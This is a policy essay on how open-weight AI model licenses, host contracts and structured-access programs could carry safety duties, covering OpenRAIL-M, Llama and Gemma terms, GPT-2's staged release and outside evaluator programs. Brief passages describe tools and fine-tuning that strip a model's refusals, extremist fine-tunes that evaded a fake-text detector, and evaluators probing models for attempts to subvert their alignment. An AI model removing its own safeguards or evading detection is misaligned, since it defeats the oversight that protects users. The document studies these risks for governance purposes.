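For open-weight models, the public evidence about contracts between developers and hosts concerns money, naming and competition. These contracts are generally confidential, so some may also require hosts to test models or report incidents. Unpublished requirements would be hard to rely on, because outsiders could not check whether the host had complied or the developer had dropped them.

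Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A group with no income that removes a model's refusals and posts the result needs no separate license under any of these thresholds, while a careful hospital may need one for Devstral 2. The clauses on hosts address risk more directly, because a host can serve thousands of strangers at once. Large 4 in its standard form needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-center chips, so most teams will depend on a host or a data center, though a determined group could still rent the chips for a few hours.

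### Whether large companies would switch

One objection is that a company can avoid any of these duties by choosing another model. Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's license had become "much more of a liability" now that Llama had real competition. Three months later, companies that wanted a permissive license could choose models from the Chinese company Z.ai as well as Alibaba's Qwen. Meta later moved to an Apache license for Muse-Glimmer, which is consistent with competitive pressure.

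Mistral is in a similar position with Large 4. The model scored 26 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 32 and cost less than a third as much per task. A host that found Mistral's conditions burdensome could offer DeepSeek instead and give up little on those measures. It might still want Large 4 for its speed, or for customers who prefer a model trained in Europe.

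Even so, seven companies were already offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published the weights, and most charged the same prices as Moonshot. If they were sharing revenue with Moonshot, they would have had less room to undercut it, though hosts may also copy a developer's prices at launch because customers expect them. Some of these companies may have been small enough to need no agreement, but Interconnected reports that Moonshot was getting US companies to sign, even though a contract with a Chinese developer could give American regulators a transaction to block. Cursor also had an alternative when it built Composer 2, because Z.ai's GLM-5 had no naming clause.

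Developers of unusually good models can therefore attach conditions without losing every large customer, at least when those conditions involve money or credit. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored 47 in the Artificial Analysis tests, against 38 for Ergo, which gives Moonshot bargaining power. Such advantages may not last long. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) appeared on October 15, and by December 1 Amazon was claiming the same distinction for Ergo. A multi-year contract would hold a host to its duties after the model had lost its lead, but a host that expects better models within weeks has good reason not to sign one.

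Hosts would probably accept a revenue share more readily than safety duties. A host knows roughly what a revenue share will cost and can pass it on to its customers. A duty to report incidents creates legal risk and may embarrass the host, while most of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. A developer could offer something in return, such as a lower revenue share, earlier access to the next model, or indemnity, which is a promise to cover legal costs if someone sues over the model's outputs. Cooley points out that companies running open-weight models themselves may lack that protection, so some might accept safety duties to get it.

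All of this assumes that the developer is willing to use some of its bargaining power for safety. Moonshot is trying to recover the cost of training and, according to Interconnected, preparing to become a public company, and every concession it makes to win a reporting duty works against those goals. If several leading developers asked for the same duties, hosts would have less to gain by switching, although an agreement among competitors on license terms could raise antitrust questions. Hosts could still use the models that Alibaba, Z.ai and others have already released under permissive licenses, which limits how much any developer can ask until newer models are much better.

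## Use restrictions and the duty to pass them on

A revenue threshold has no effect on a small group that runs scams with a free model. Developers have tried to cover such users with use restrictions, which forbid particular uses regardless of who the user is or how much they earn. Programmers put similar terms in software licenses long before anyone licensed model weights. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) mentions licenses meant to prevent military use, and the 2002 license for JSON, a data format, which required people to use the software "for Good, not Evil." An insurance company could not tell from that rule whether it was allowed to use the software to reject claims. Model developers have mostly written longer and more specific lists of forbidden uses, along with terms meant to keep those restrictions in force when the model is passed on.

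A license that lists restricted uses also has to define which later models count as derivatives, or a user could escape the restrictions by fine-tuning the model slightly. It also needs a pass-on clause, which requires anyone who shares the model to impose the same restrictions on the next user. Most such licenses let the developer terminate the rights of a user who breaks the terms.

The best-known licenses of this kind are the Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs. The initiative behind them organized a symposium on the idea in 2020 and later helped write a license for the language model BLOOM (Responsible AI Licenses, *From RAIL to Open RAIL*). BLOOM's license is dated May 19, 2022 (BigScience, 2022), and that August BigScience adapted it into OpenRAIL-M, which any developer can use.

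### OpenRAIL-M clause by clause

Paragraph 1 defines a derivative very broadly, to include both modified versions of the model and any other model trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. Stanford's Alpaca, for example, was trained on examples generated by an OpenAI model. If that model had been licensed under OpenRAIL-M, Alpaca would probably have counted as a derivative, even though it contained none of the OpenAI model's weights.

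Paragraphs 2 and 3 grant permission under copyright and patents. Users may copy, modify and share the model for free anywhere in the world, and the permission is perpetual and irrevocable. BigScience modeled this part on permissive open-source licenses.

Under paragraph 4, a company that fine-tunes the model to draft contracts and sells the result to a host must write the use restrictions into the sales agreement as an enforceable term. It must also hand over a copy of OpenRAIL-M, mark the files it changed and keep the original notices. Paragraph 5 requires the host to make its own customers comply. The seller may otherwise set its own terms, including a price, because BigScience accepts any license for a derivative as long as it includes the restrictions.

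Some companies act on this duty. The South Korean phone company SK Telecom, for example, tells developers in its *BigScience RAIL Guide* to apply the same restrictions to derivative models and to consult its open-source office when building a service on a language model.

Some of the thirteen restrictions are much broader than others. The ban on false information applies only if the user's purpose is to harm others. The ban on discrimination also covers uses that have a discriminatory effect, so a bank that screens loan applicants with the model could break it without intending to disadvantage anyone. Another restriction forbids generating information for use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes. BigScience gives the example of predicting that someone will commit fraud, but read literally, the ban would also stop a legal charity from using the model to help a refugee prepare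 an asylum claim.

Users must also disclose that text is machine-generated. In reply to yjernite's *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a researcher objected that BLOOM's version of this rule affected the whole field of linguistic steganography. The field studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and labeling the text would reveal where they are hidden.

Under paragraph 6, the developer claims no rights in what users generate, but users may not use an output in a way that breaks the license. Paragraph 7 reserves the developer's right to restrict the model remotely, though this has little effect on a downloaded file. It also requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version," which could serve as a duty to install safety updates if applied to a host.

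OpenRAIL-M has no general clause that ends the license for a breach. A user who sues over patents loses the patent license, but the text provides no similar penalty for using the model to impersonate a politician. The developer would have to argue that it never permitted that use, since it granted the rights subject to the license's terms. BigCode, an open research project that builds models for writing code, made this argument easier in its own version by stating that compliance with the restrictions "is a condition to the grants."

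### How Llama's and Gemma's terms differ

People who redistribute Llama 4 must include a copy of Meta's agreement, but they don't have to write Meta's use restrictions into their own contracts. By using the model, the next user agrees to the restrictions directly with Meta, if a court accepts that use counts as agreement.

Meta's license incorporates by reference a separate policy, posted on a web page, that lists forbidden uses. Meta can edit that page, and it is unclear whether a new ban would bind someone who had already downloaded the model. BigScience's list is part of the license itself and stays the same once a developer has released a model under it.

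The lists also forbid different things. OpenRAIL-M bans all medical advice, while Meta bans only unauthorized or unlicensed practice, so a doctor may use Llama 4 to help interpret a blood test. Meta bans military use, which BigScience's list doesn't mention. Meta also forbids removing safety measures, which Heretic's software is designed to do, and requires developers to tell users about any known dangers of their systems.

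Anyone who uses Llama 4 or its outputs to improve a model and then distributes that model must also begin the model's name with "Llama." Meta presumably wanted the publicity, but the rule also helps outsiders trace where a model came from if its developer complies.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* follow BigScience's design more closely. They define derivatives in nearly the same words and require people who share the model to put the restrictions into their own agreements. They also let Google end the agreement if a user breaks the terms, and the user must then delete all copies of Gemma and its derivatives. Meta's termination clause requires a user to delete "the Llama Materials," which means Meta's model and documentation or any portion of them. A user would probably have to delete a fully fine-tuned Llama, but might be able to keep a LoRA adapter because it contains none of Meta's weights.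 An adapter for Gemma would almost certainly count as a derivative under Google's definition.

These terms now cover only older Gemma models. On April 2, 2026, Google released Gemma 4, the first Gemma models under Apache 2.0. Google's announcement, *Gemma 4* (2026), promised that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service." *Google DeepMind Releases CellGemma, an Open Model for Cell Drug Response* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that CellGemma, which Google released on December 1, is also under Apache 2.0. CellGemma predicts how cells respond to drugs and gene edits. Apache 2.0 contains no use restrictions, though a developer that still believed in them might have wanted one against dangerous biological work for this model.

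### Territorial exclusions

Some developers also restrict where people may use a model. Tencent (2025), a Chinese technology company, released the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 under a license that excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The company gives no reason in the license, but it may have wanted to avoid regulation such as the EU's AI Act, whose duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025.

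Meta's exclusion for Llama 4's multimodal models depends on where a person lives or a company is based, while Tencent's depends on where the use takes place. An engineer who lives in France could use Hunyuan for a personal project while visiting Boston, but could not use multimodal Llama 4 for that project anywhere. Tencent's exclusion also covers outputs, so an advertising agency in Singapore that generated a picture with Hunyuan would not be licensed to display it on a billboard in Paris.

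Tencent's Hunyuan license lists twenty forbidden uses, the first of which is use outside the permitted territory. Redistributors must include this list in their own agreements, so a company in Brazil that fine-tunes Hunyuan must forbid its customers to use the new model in Germany, which is outside the territory.

A website can apply a territorial rule more easily than most use restrictions, because it can estimate where a visitor is. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that when Meta released Llama 3.2, its Hugging Face pages blocked visitors in the EU from downloading the multimodal models. A block on Meta's own pages would not stop someone from getting a copy that another user had posted.

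Tencent has dropped the exclusion for Hy3, a newer language model. VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size* reports that geographical restrictions hindered adoption of the preview version. The full version came out under Apache 2.0 on July 6, 2026, as Willison noted in *tencent/Hy3* (2026). Tencent is now working with Cafe24, an e-commerce company in South Korea, to offer the model there.

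### Copyleft for models

OpenRAIL-M applies copyleft to use restrictions. Every derivative of the model must carry them, but a company can keep the derivative's weights and code secret. Ordinary copyleft does roughly the opposite, requiring openness without restricting use.

*Legal Aspects for Software Developers Interested in Generative AI Applications* (2024) explains that how much a developer would have to publish depends on the type of copyleft. Weak copyleft would cover only the parts the developer modified, such as the weights or the training code. Strong copyleft could require the developer to release the complete derivative, including any new training data, under a compatible license, which they may have no right to do. For example, a hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient records could not publish those records, so it might be unable to share the model with another hospital.

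*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) argues for reproducible builds, in which others can recreate the same result from what the developer has published. This would help outsiders check how a model was made, but it would heavily burden small teams.

A license could pass on a safety duty in the same way, and BigCode has come close. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), anyone who shares a modified version of BigCode's model must include a model card (a document that describes a model's abilities and limits) at least as good as the original. A stricter clause could require developers to rerun the original model's safety tests on each derivative and publish the results. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template for such a card, though it recommends the new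 tests rather than requiring them.

Compliance with this duty would be much easier to check than compliance with a ban on medical advice. Anyone could open a derivative's page and see whether it listed the test results, but checking their accuracy would mean running the tests again. The duty would not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous derivative with accurate test results.

A developer can't easily combine use restrictions with a copyleft license such as the GPL. The GPL forbids adding restrictions for later users, while OpenRAIL-M requires them. Someone who merged a GPL model with an OpenRAIL-M model could not share the result without breaking one of the licenses.

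### The 500-model audit

In work presented at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, Chae and colleagues also measured how common acceptable use policies were among the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. Of these, 425 (85.0%) had an explicit license and 307 (61.4%) had a permissive one, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT. Only 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy.

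The last figure would have been about 40% if the researchers had counted Alibaba's policy for Qwen, whose models made up 96 of the 500. They didn't count it because neither the model cards nor the licenses mention it. That seems right, since someone could download Qwen and never learn that the policy existed.

Almost every model had a model card, and about three-quarters of the models had safety-specific fields. But many cards only warned in general terms, for example that the model might produce harmful content, and did not describe how the developer had tested it. More popular models were not documented any better.

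### Apache 2.0 and the Qwen policy

Chae and colleagues argue that a separate use policy conflicts with Apache 2.0. Section 2 grants broad rights to copy, modify and distribute the work, without limiting the purpose. Section 4 lists what people must do when they redistribute it, such as keeping the notices, and Chae and colleagues read this list as complete. They also say that users don't have to accept the license, citing Section 9. That section concerns warranties, but they are right that Apache 2.0 does not ask for acceptance.

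Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen restricts harmful and deceptive uses. Suppose a marketing company downloads a Qwen model and uses it to write thousands of fake reviews. The company may be breaking consumer law, but its license allows any use, and it never agreed to Alibaba's policy. The policy's penalties include warnings and removal, which make more sense for customers of an online service than for someone with a copy of the weights.

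A developer who releases a model under Apache 2.0 can still ask people to agree separately to a use policy before they download it, as the developers of Apertus do, but the license won't bind later users to that policy. Chae and colleagues' conclusion that Apache 2.0 leaves "no doctrinal room" for use restrictions is therefore slightly too strong.

To fix this, Chae and colleagues drafted a revision of Apache 2.0 that attaches a use policy and replaces the copyright notice with a model card. The revision also covers outputs and training data, and it would no longer count as an open-source license.

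### Who should write the list

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), by McDuff, Contractor and colleagues, argues for standard use restrictions. They found that RAILs had spread quickly, especially among projects with large models, and took this as a sign that developers found existing open-source licenses too loose. But developers were also customizing the RAILs' text. The paper proposes standard clauses and a tool to assemble a license from a developer's choices.

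Standard clauses would help companies that use several models. A developer of medical software who combined a model under OpenRAIL-M with Llama 4 and a Hunyuan model would face three different rules. OpenRAIL-M bans all medical advice, Llama 4's license bans unlicensed practice, and Tencent's license for Hunyuan also bans high-stakes automated decisions in medicine. The developer's lawyers would have to analyze each rule or apply the strictest one to the whole product.

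The Open Source Initiative objects to any restriction on fields of use, so better wording would not satisfy it. Territorial exclusions also break its rule against discrimination. In the Initiative's forum thread *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, one commenter complained of Llama 4 that "Europeans are excluded."

Others object to private companies making rules for the public. Chae and colleagues, citing earlier work by Kevin Klyman, report that use policies differ widely between developers, who write them alone and enforce them with little transparency. On this view, a restriction is defensible only if it is clear, predictable and proportionate, and if society broadly agrees that the conduct is wrong. A ban on exploiting children meets this test. Tencent's ban on use that "disrespects the social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions" fails because those standards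 conflict. BigScience's ban on use in law enforcement is easier to understand, but people disagree about which tools the police should have, and elected legislatures can settle that question.

BigScience wrote in BLOOM's license that it did not aim to impose its values on users. That is hard to reconcile with binding restrictions on uses that may be lawful. BigCode's FAQ page, *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, includes a question about why BigCode should decide what is appropriate. A standards body could make this decision instead of individual developers. The RAIL initiative was working on a standard with IEEE, an engineers' association, but IEEE, like the developers, is not accountable to voters.

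The complaint about private rules is stronger when users have few models to choose from. In 2026 they have many, so a police department that dislikes BigScience's terms can use a Qwen model instead. But a scammer can also switch models, which makes the restrictions less useful.

### The move toward permissive terms

In 2026, Google, Tencent and Meta each released at least one model under Apache 2.0, which doesn't restrict use, after attaching lists of forbidden uses to earlier models. The audit took place before all three releases, and 17 of the 106 models with use policies were Google's Gemma models, so the share of new models with use restrictions is probably lower now.

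Developers who find software licenses a poor fit for models can also use OpenMDW, a permissive license that two open-source nonprofits, the Linux Foundation and the PyTorch Foundation, introduced in 2025. It applies one set of terms to whatever parts of a model a developer releases, including the weights, code, documentation and training data. Version 1.1, released on May 28, 2026, grants broad rights to use, modify and redistribute these materials and addresses the model's outputs. NVIDIA announced that it would use OpenMDW for future releases in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron families, which include models for robotics, simulation, quantum computing and AI agents.

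The OpenMDW project counted its own users in *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). By the end of August, it had found 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers, excluding compressed copies and other duplicates. NVIDIA accounted for 30 of the 48. The other publishers included Arcee AI, which moved its Trinity language models to OpenMDW, and Poolside, which used it for coding models. Adoption is therefore still small and depends heavily on one company.

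OpenMDW also weakens one of the arguments for RAILs. McDuff and colleagues thought developers were turning to new licenses because the old ones restricted too little. Arcee wanted a license that covered all the materials in a model release, and it found one in OpenMDW, which has no use restrictions.

Commercial conditions have lasted better than use restrictions, at least for developers with models that hosts want. Moonshot and Mistral added terms for hosts in the same year that Google and Tencent dropped their use restrictions. A condition on hosts can bring in money, whereas a ban on harmful uses earns the developer nothing and may deter lawful customers whose lawyers find it too vague. Google's old terms still apply to every earlier Gemma model, but a company that dislikes them can use Gemma 4.

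## Sharing models with research institutions under agreement

A public license covers anyone who downloads a model, including people who will ignore the license. A developer can avoid that problem by choosing a few institutions and signing an agreement with each one. OpenAI tried this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. The company feared people would use it to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse.

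### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The version with 124 million weights came out in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the delays gave OpenAI time to study the risks of the smaller models before deciding whether to release the larger ones.

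OpenAI gave four research institutions early access to a model. Each partner signed a noncommercial agreement to receive the model, used a secure interface to generate text from it, or did both. After lengthy negotiations, OpenAI published a summary of the terms so that other developers could adapt them.

OpenAI's license was free, and partners could not transfer it or extend it to others. It covered internal research on language processing, and an exhibit to each agreement listed the uses OpenAI had approved for that partner. Partners could not give the model to third parties, use it commercially, or publish derivative works without permission. They had to update OpenAI every four weeks and write a final report.

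A partner that wanted to publish its findings had to send OpenAI the manuscript 30 days before submitting it and wait for written approval, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. This protected partners whose results merely embarrassed OpenAI, but OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground, and the published summary mentions no appeal process.

The agreement significantly limited OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited. If hackers had stolen the model from a university's server, the university could in principle have owed OpenAI far more than the project's budget. The agreement expired at the end of the evaluation period, and either side could end it earlier with 30 days' notice. OpenAI could also end it if the partner committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days of a warning, but this would be little help after a leak, which can't be undone.

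### What the partners studied

Researchers working with Cornell University studied whether people believe news stories written by a language model. In one experiment, OpenAI had each of the three larger versions of GPT-2 write 300 stories from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean ship. For each version, 200 people read one story and rated its clarity, accuracy and believability. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. The largest version averaged 6.91, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the 774-million version. OpenAI had already published the 774-million version, so the result suggested that releasing the largest one would give propagandists little additional help. The evidence was narrow, though, because every story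 started from the same sentence.

The Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 separately on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. The resulting models used each movement's vocabulary and mostly reflected its views. The center ran a small sample of their output through Grover, a detector of machine-written news. Fine-tuning sharply reduced the share of fake text that Grover detected, although it still correctly classified nearly all human writing.

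The University of Oregon was designing prompts to reveal GPT-2's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether statistical methods could still detect the model's text after fine-tuning. OpenAI's report on the final release includes results only from Cornell and Middlebury, so the other two projects probably had less influence on the decision.

OpenAI credited the partnerships with giving it confidence to publish the full model, but the partners' findings were mixed. Cornell's suggested that the last step of the release was a small one, while Middlebury's gave a reason for caution about any version that people could fine-tune. OpenAI had also monitored online forums and found that the people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding, though it could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. It had built a detector that recognized the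 largest model's text with about 95% accuracy. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective, because a group at Brown University had published a similar one. The partnerships may therefore have done more to inform OpenAI than to determine whether it released the weights.

### What ordinary access leaves out

Cornell's experiment didn't require access to GPT-2, because OpenAI generated the stories, but Middlebury had to change the model's weights. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access into three levels. With black-box access, a researcher sends prompts and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the researcher fine-tune the model and see its activations, the intermediate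 numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

Black-box testing can miss rare failures. Suppose a model gives working instructions for a weapon once in 5,000 attempts. A tester who asks 500 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing them. Someone who can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs may notice that a dangerous answer is unlikely but possible, and someone who can fine-tune the model can remove its refusals and test whether it then gives the instructions. This access carries some risk for the developer. For example, outsiders can use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design.

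Developers can provide much of this without sharing the weights. They can fine-tune the model on a researcher's data and let the researcher query the result. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that developers can also offer the base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant, through an ordinary API. A more specialized API can return the model's activations.

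The weights matter most in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behavior. *Beyond Release* (2025) cites interpretability as an example of research that often requires access to weights. A researcher may not know what to measure until partway through the project, and an interface offers only the operations its designers anticipated.

Having the model file also lets researchers repeat an experiment later. Developers often withdraw old models when they release new ones, and researchers who relied on the company's servers then cannot check earlier results. The developer could instead promise to keep a fixed version running.

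Even a complete copy of a model's weights is not enough to answer some questions about it. An investigator who wants to know whether a company trained its model on the answers to a safety test has to see the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this "outside-the-box" access, which also covers source code, logs and internal documents.

### Structured access

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found that developers' interfaces were too shallow and inflexible for much outside research. Proposals for structured access aim to fix that while the developer keeps the weights. Charnock and colleagues propose matching the depth of access to the model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access. They reserve white-box access for cases such as a step change in capability or a release decision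 that depends on the results.

The length of access also affects what evaluators can test. Charnock and colleagues report that the testing organization Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some evaluations take more than 20 business days. A team with only a few days will mostly run tests it has already built. To limit leaks during longer access periods, Charnock and colleagues suggest borrowing safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of everything an evaluator opens, and rooms where people can read documents but not remove them.

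In *Position Paper*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) recommend that companies publish their criteria for extending and withdrawing access. They also recommend testing a model separately under each kind of access, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in a chat window may comply after fine-tuning. A company could first offer fine-tuning through its own interface, see what people do with it, and turn it off if the results were bad, which it could not do after publishing the weights.

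### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who tests whether a model will write a scam email may break the developer's terms just by asking. The developer could then close the researcher's account or threaten to sue. Under a safe harbor, a developer promises in advance not to punish people who test its model in good faith. *Beyond Release* lists safe harbor evaluations among the calls for independent scrutiny of closed models.

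A developer's promise not to penalize good-faith research would have to cover account closures as well as lawsuits to be useful, because losing access can end a project faster than a court case. It would also have to define good faith. Reasonable conditions include leaving real users' data alone and telling the developer about a serious flaw before publishing it. The promise would bind only the developer, so protecting researchers from prosecutors or other companies would require legislation.

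It is hard to design a safe harbor that scammers can't exploit, because a scammer's prompts can look just like a researcher's. Requiring people to register beforehand would help, but a developer that controlled registration could turn away its harshest critics. An independent body could handle it instead.

OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024) offered testers much less security. OpenAI invited safety researchers to try upcoming models, including o3-mini, through its API. They could use the models only for safety research and could not share their access. OpenAI could review their prompts and the model's answers. It could also change or cancel the service, so researchers had no assurance that they could continue testing after finding a problem.

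Researchers who study open-weight models don't risk losing an account, but the license can still restrict their work. A researcher who fine-tunes Llama 4 to measure how easily its refusals disappear may be breaking Meta's ban on removing safety measures, even if they never share the altered version. A developer could solve this by adding one sentence to the license that exempts good-faith safety research.

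### OpenAI's models at the national laboratories

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its closed models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would move Venado to a secure, classified network. That network is cut off from OpenAI's ordinary service, so a copy of the weights presumably had to go onto the government's system.

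The model was running by August. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) identified it as o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, listed studying aging plutonium as one intended use. OpenAI had promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work, as well as safety advice from its researchers with security clearances.

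These conditions are stricter in some ways than those for GPT-2. The model runs on a guarded machine, and its users work for institutions that already handle nuclear secrets. But the laboratories mainly want to use the model for their own science, whereas Cornell and Middlebury were studying how people could misuse GPT-2. Researchers on a classified network would also find it hard to publish anything they learned about the model's flaws.

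OpenAI has since extended its work with the laboratories. In December 2025 it signed a memorandum with the US Department of Energy that left the terms of individual projects to later agreements (OpenAI, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*, 2025). OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) set out some of those terms in July. About 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities would get access to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, worth $4 million in total, or about $2,000 each.

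OpenAI limited more sensitive access to smaller groups. Selected laboratory researchers with eligible biology projects could use GPT-Rosalind, a specialized model, and selected security researchers could use advanced hacking capabilities for defensive work. "Trusted" laboratory leaders would get some models early. OpenAI therefore decides who is trustworthy, even though the government already vets these institutions.

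### Programs for academics and outside evaluators

OpenAI's largest program for academics gives them a product, ChatGPT, which the company offered free to 100,000 researchers in July 2026. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) reports that the company had received more than 13,000 applications, covering up to 65,000 people, by August 10. OpenAI filled the first 10,000 places by lottery among eligible applicants.

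In November OpenAI raised the target to 200,000 researchers and offered 50,000 new grants, this time first come, first served. Under its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, each recipient can bring in two collaborators, so the new grants could reach 150,000 people. Participants get ChatGPT Plus, a consumer subscription. A chemist can use it to plan an experiment, but it gives someone studying the model itself little more access than any other subscriber has.

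Google's program is much smaller. Reuters' *Google DeepMind, Google Cloud to allow European researchers access to frontier models* (2026) reports that up to 200 European scientists will get access to the company's models and scientific tools, along with $3 million in computing credits. That comes to $15,000 each if Google admits all 200 and divides the credits evenly.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives some biologists access to a model that refuses less. It is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. This access is closer to what a safety researcher needs, though the program exists to support biology research.

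Outside evaluators get deeper access, but there are very few of them. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers secure access to early versions of the model. In September 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to go further by giving evaluators desks, badges and laptops at OpenAI and letting them publish their findings. Ten days later the company confirmed that outsiders could test models during training, but it had not set any access terms, according to *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026).

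On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment during training and internal use. Agreed rules limit their access, but Apollo may publicly explain the limits. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

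AI safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organizations but argues that they lack the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Both criticisms seem to describe the terms fairly. Even so, Apollo's right to explain its limits is an improvement on the GPT-2 agreement, under which partners needed OpenAI's approval to publish. Readers can better judge a favorable finding if they know what the evaluators were not allowed to see.

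### Sharing as a condition of release

Developers offer all of these programs voluntarily. A law could instead forbid a developer to release a model until independent researchers had studied it. The European Union has come closest to this. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against deliberate misuse, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't define "appropriate", and neither document appears to give a university the right to study a particular model.

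A mandatory study would be most valuable for open-weight models, because the developer can't withdraw the model if researchers find a problem after release. The study would have to be quick, since a nine-month delay like GPT-2's would be more than twice the gap in 2026 between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones. A month of testing would reduce a developer's lead by much less and still give evaluators more than the few days they often get.

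If the developer chose the institutions, it could favor researchers who depend on it for funding or future access. A government could favor its own priorities and might exclude foreign universities. *Beyond Release* warns that choosing people by their field may shut out useful work nobody had foreseen. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raises the concern that access programs could entrench inequalities between institutions. It would be reasonable for an independent body to check applicants' security and competence, then fill some places by lottery. OpenAI's academic program has used a lottery, though for access that carried much less risk.

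Paying for researchers' access to models is harder now than it was in 2019. At four bytes per weight, the full GPT-2 took up about 6 gigabytes, and a university could run it on hardware it already had. Kimi K3 is about 260 times as large and needs data-center equipment. Developers also have to pay staff to set up accounts, answer questions and watch for leaks. If they cover the researchers' costs too, the researchers have a reason to please them. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture at least $1 billion over five years in an arrangement that includes evaluating its models. When it announced the arrangement, Anthropic conceded that the money should come from pooled or government funds. Constantin notes that these don't exist yet. A fee on every developer that releases a frontier model could create such a fund.

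Researchers would also need the right to publish without the developer's consent. A short delay is reasonable when a paper describes a flaw that the developer can still fix. Agreements could adapt GPT-2's 30-day review so that researchers could publish once it ended, unless an outside arbiter agreed with the developer that publication was too dangerous. For open weights, the arbiter would have to be more careful, since a developer can't repair the copies people have already downloaded.

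Sharing derivative models helps other researchers check results, but it can be unsafe. Few people would want Middlebury's jihadist version of GPT-2 on a public website, but another laboratory can't confirm a finding about a fine-tuned model unless it can use that model or make its own. The developer or a public computing center could keep such derivatives on its servers and let other approved researchers query them.

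An open-weight license could impose a narrower duty without any new law, by requiring companies that fine-tune the model and sell access to the result to let approved researchers study the new version. Under such a license, Cursor would have had to give researchers access to Composer 2, which it built on Kimi K2.5. The researchers could check whether fine-tuning had weakened the original model's refusals, and the company could still keep its weights secret from competitors. A company that expected an inspection would also have more reason to test its model first. As with other safety duties, though, companies could avoid this one by starting from a permissively licensed model.

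### Leaks and the number of partners

Solaiman and colleagues recognized that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. If each institution with a copy of the weights independently had a 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with four institutions, about 63% with 100, and nearly 100% with 1,000.

OpenAI reported no leak from its GPT-2 partners, while the LLaMA weights leaked after Meta offered them to researchers by application. These two cases can't establish how much the number of recipients affected the risk of a leak, because LLaMA was also far more useful to steal. GPT-2's smaller versions were already public, and anyone who waited a few months could download the largest one legally.

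OpenAI's academic program can admit 200,000 people because none of them receives the weights. If someone shares a password or misuses the model, OpenAI can close the account. Application forms and lotteries work well for this kind of access, but they are much riskier for sharing weights, because a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights permanently available to everyone.

OpenAI's four assessors of 2026 have far deeper access than the academics, but there are only as many of them as there were partners for GPT-2. Such programs stay small partly because their terms must be negotiated. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then letting them use several models under the same terms, as some genetics researchers do with shared data. A few dozen universities could join such a scheme and examine models on the developers' servers. Interpretability researchers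 who need the weights would still have to work on a guarded machine or study an open-weight model instead.

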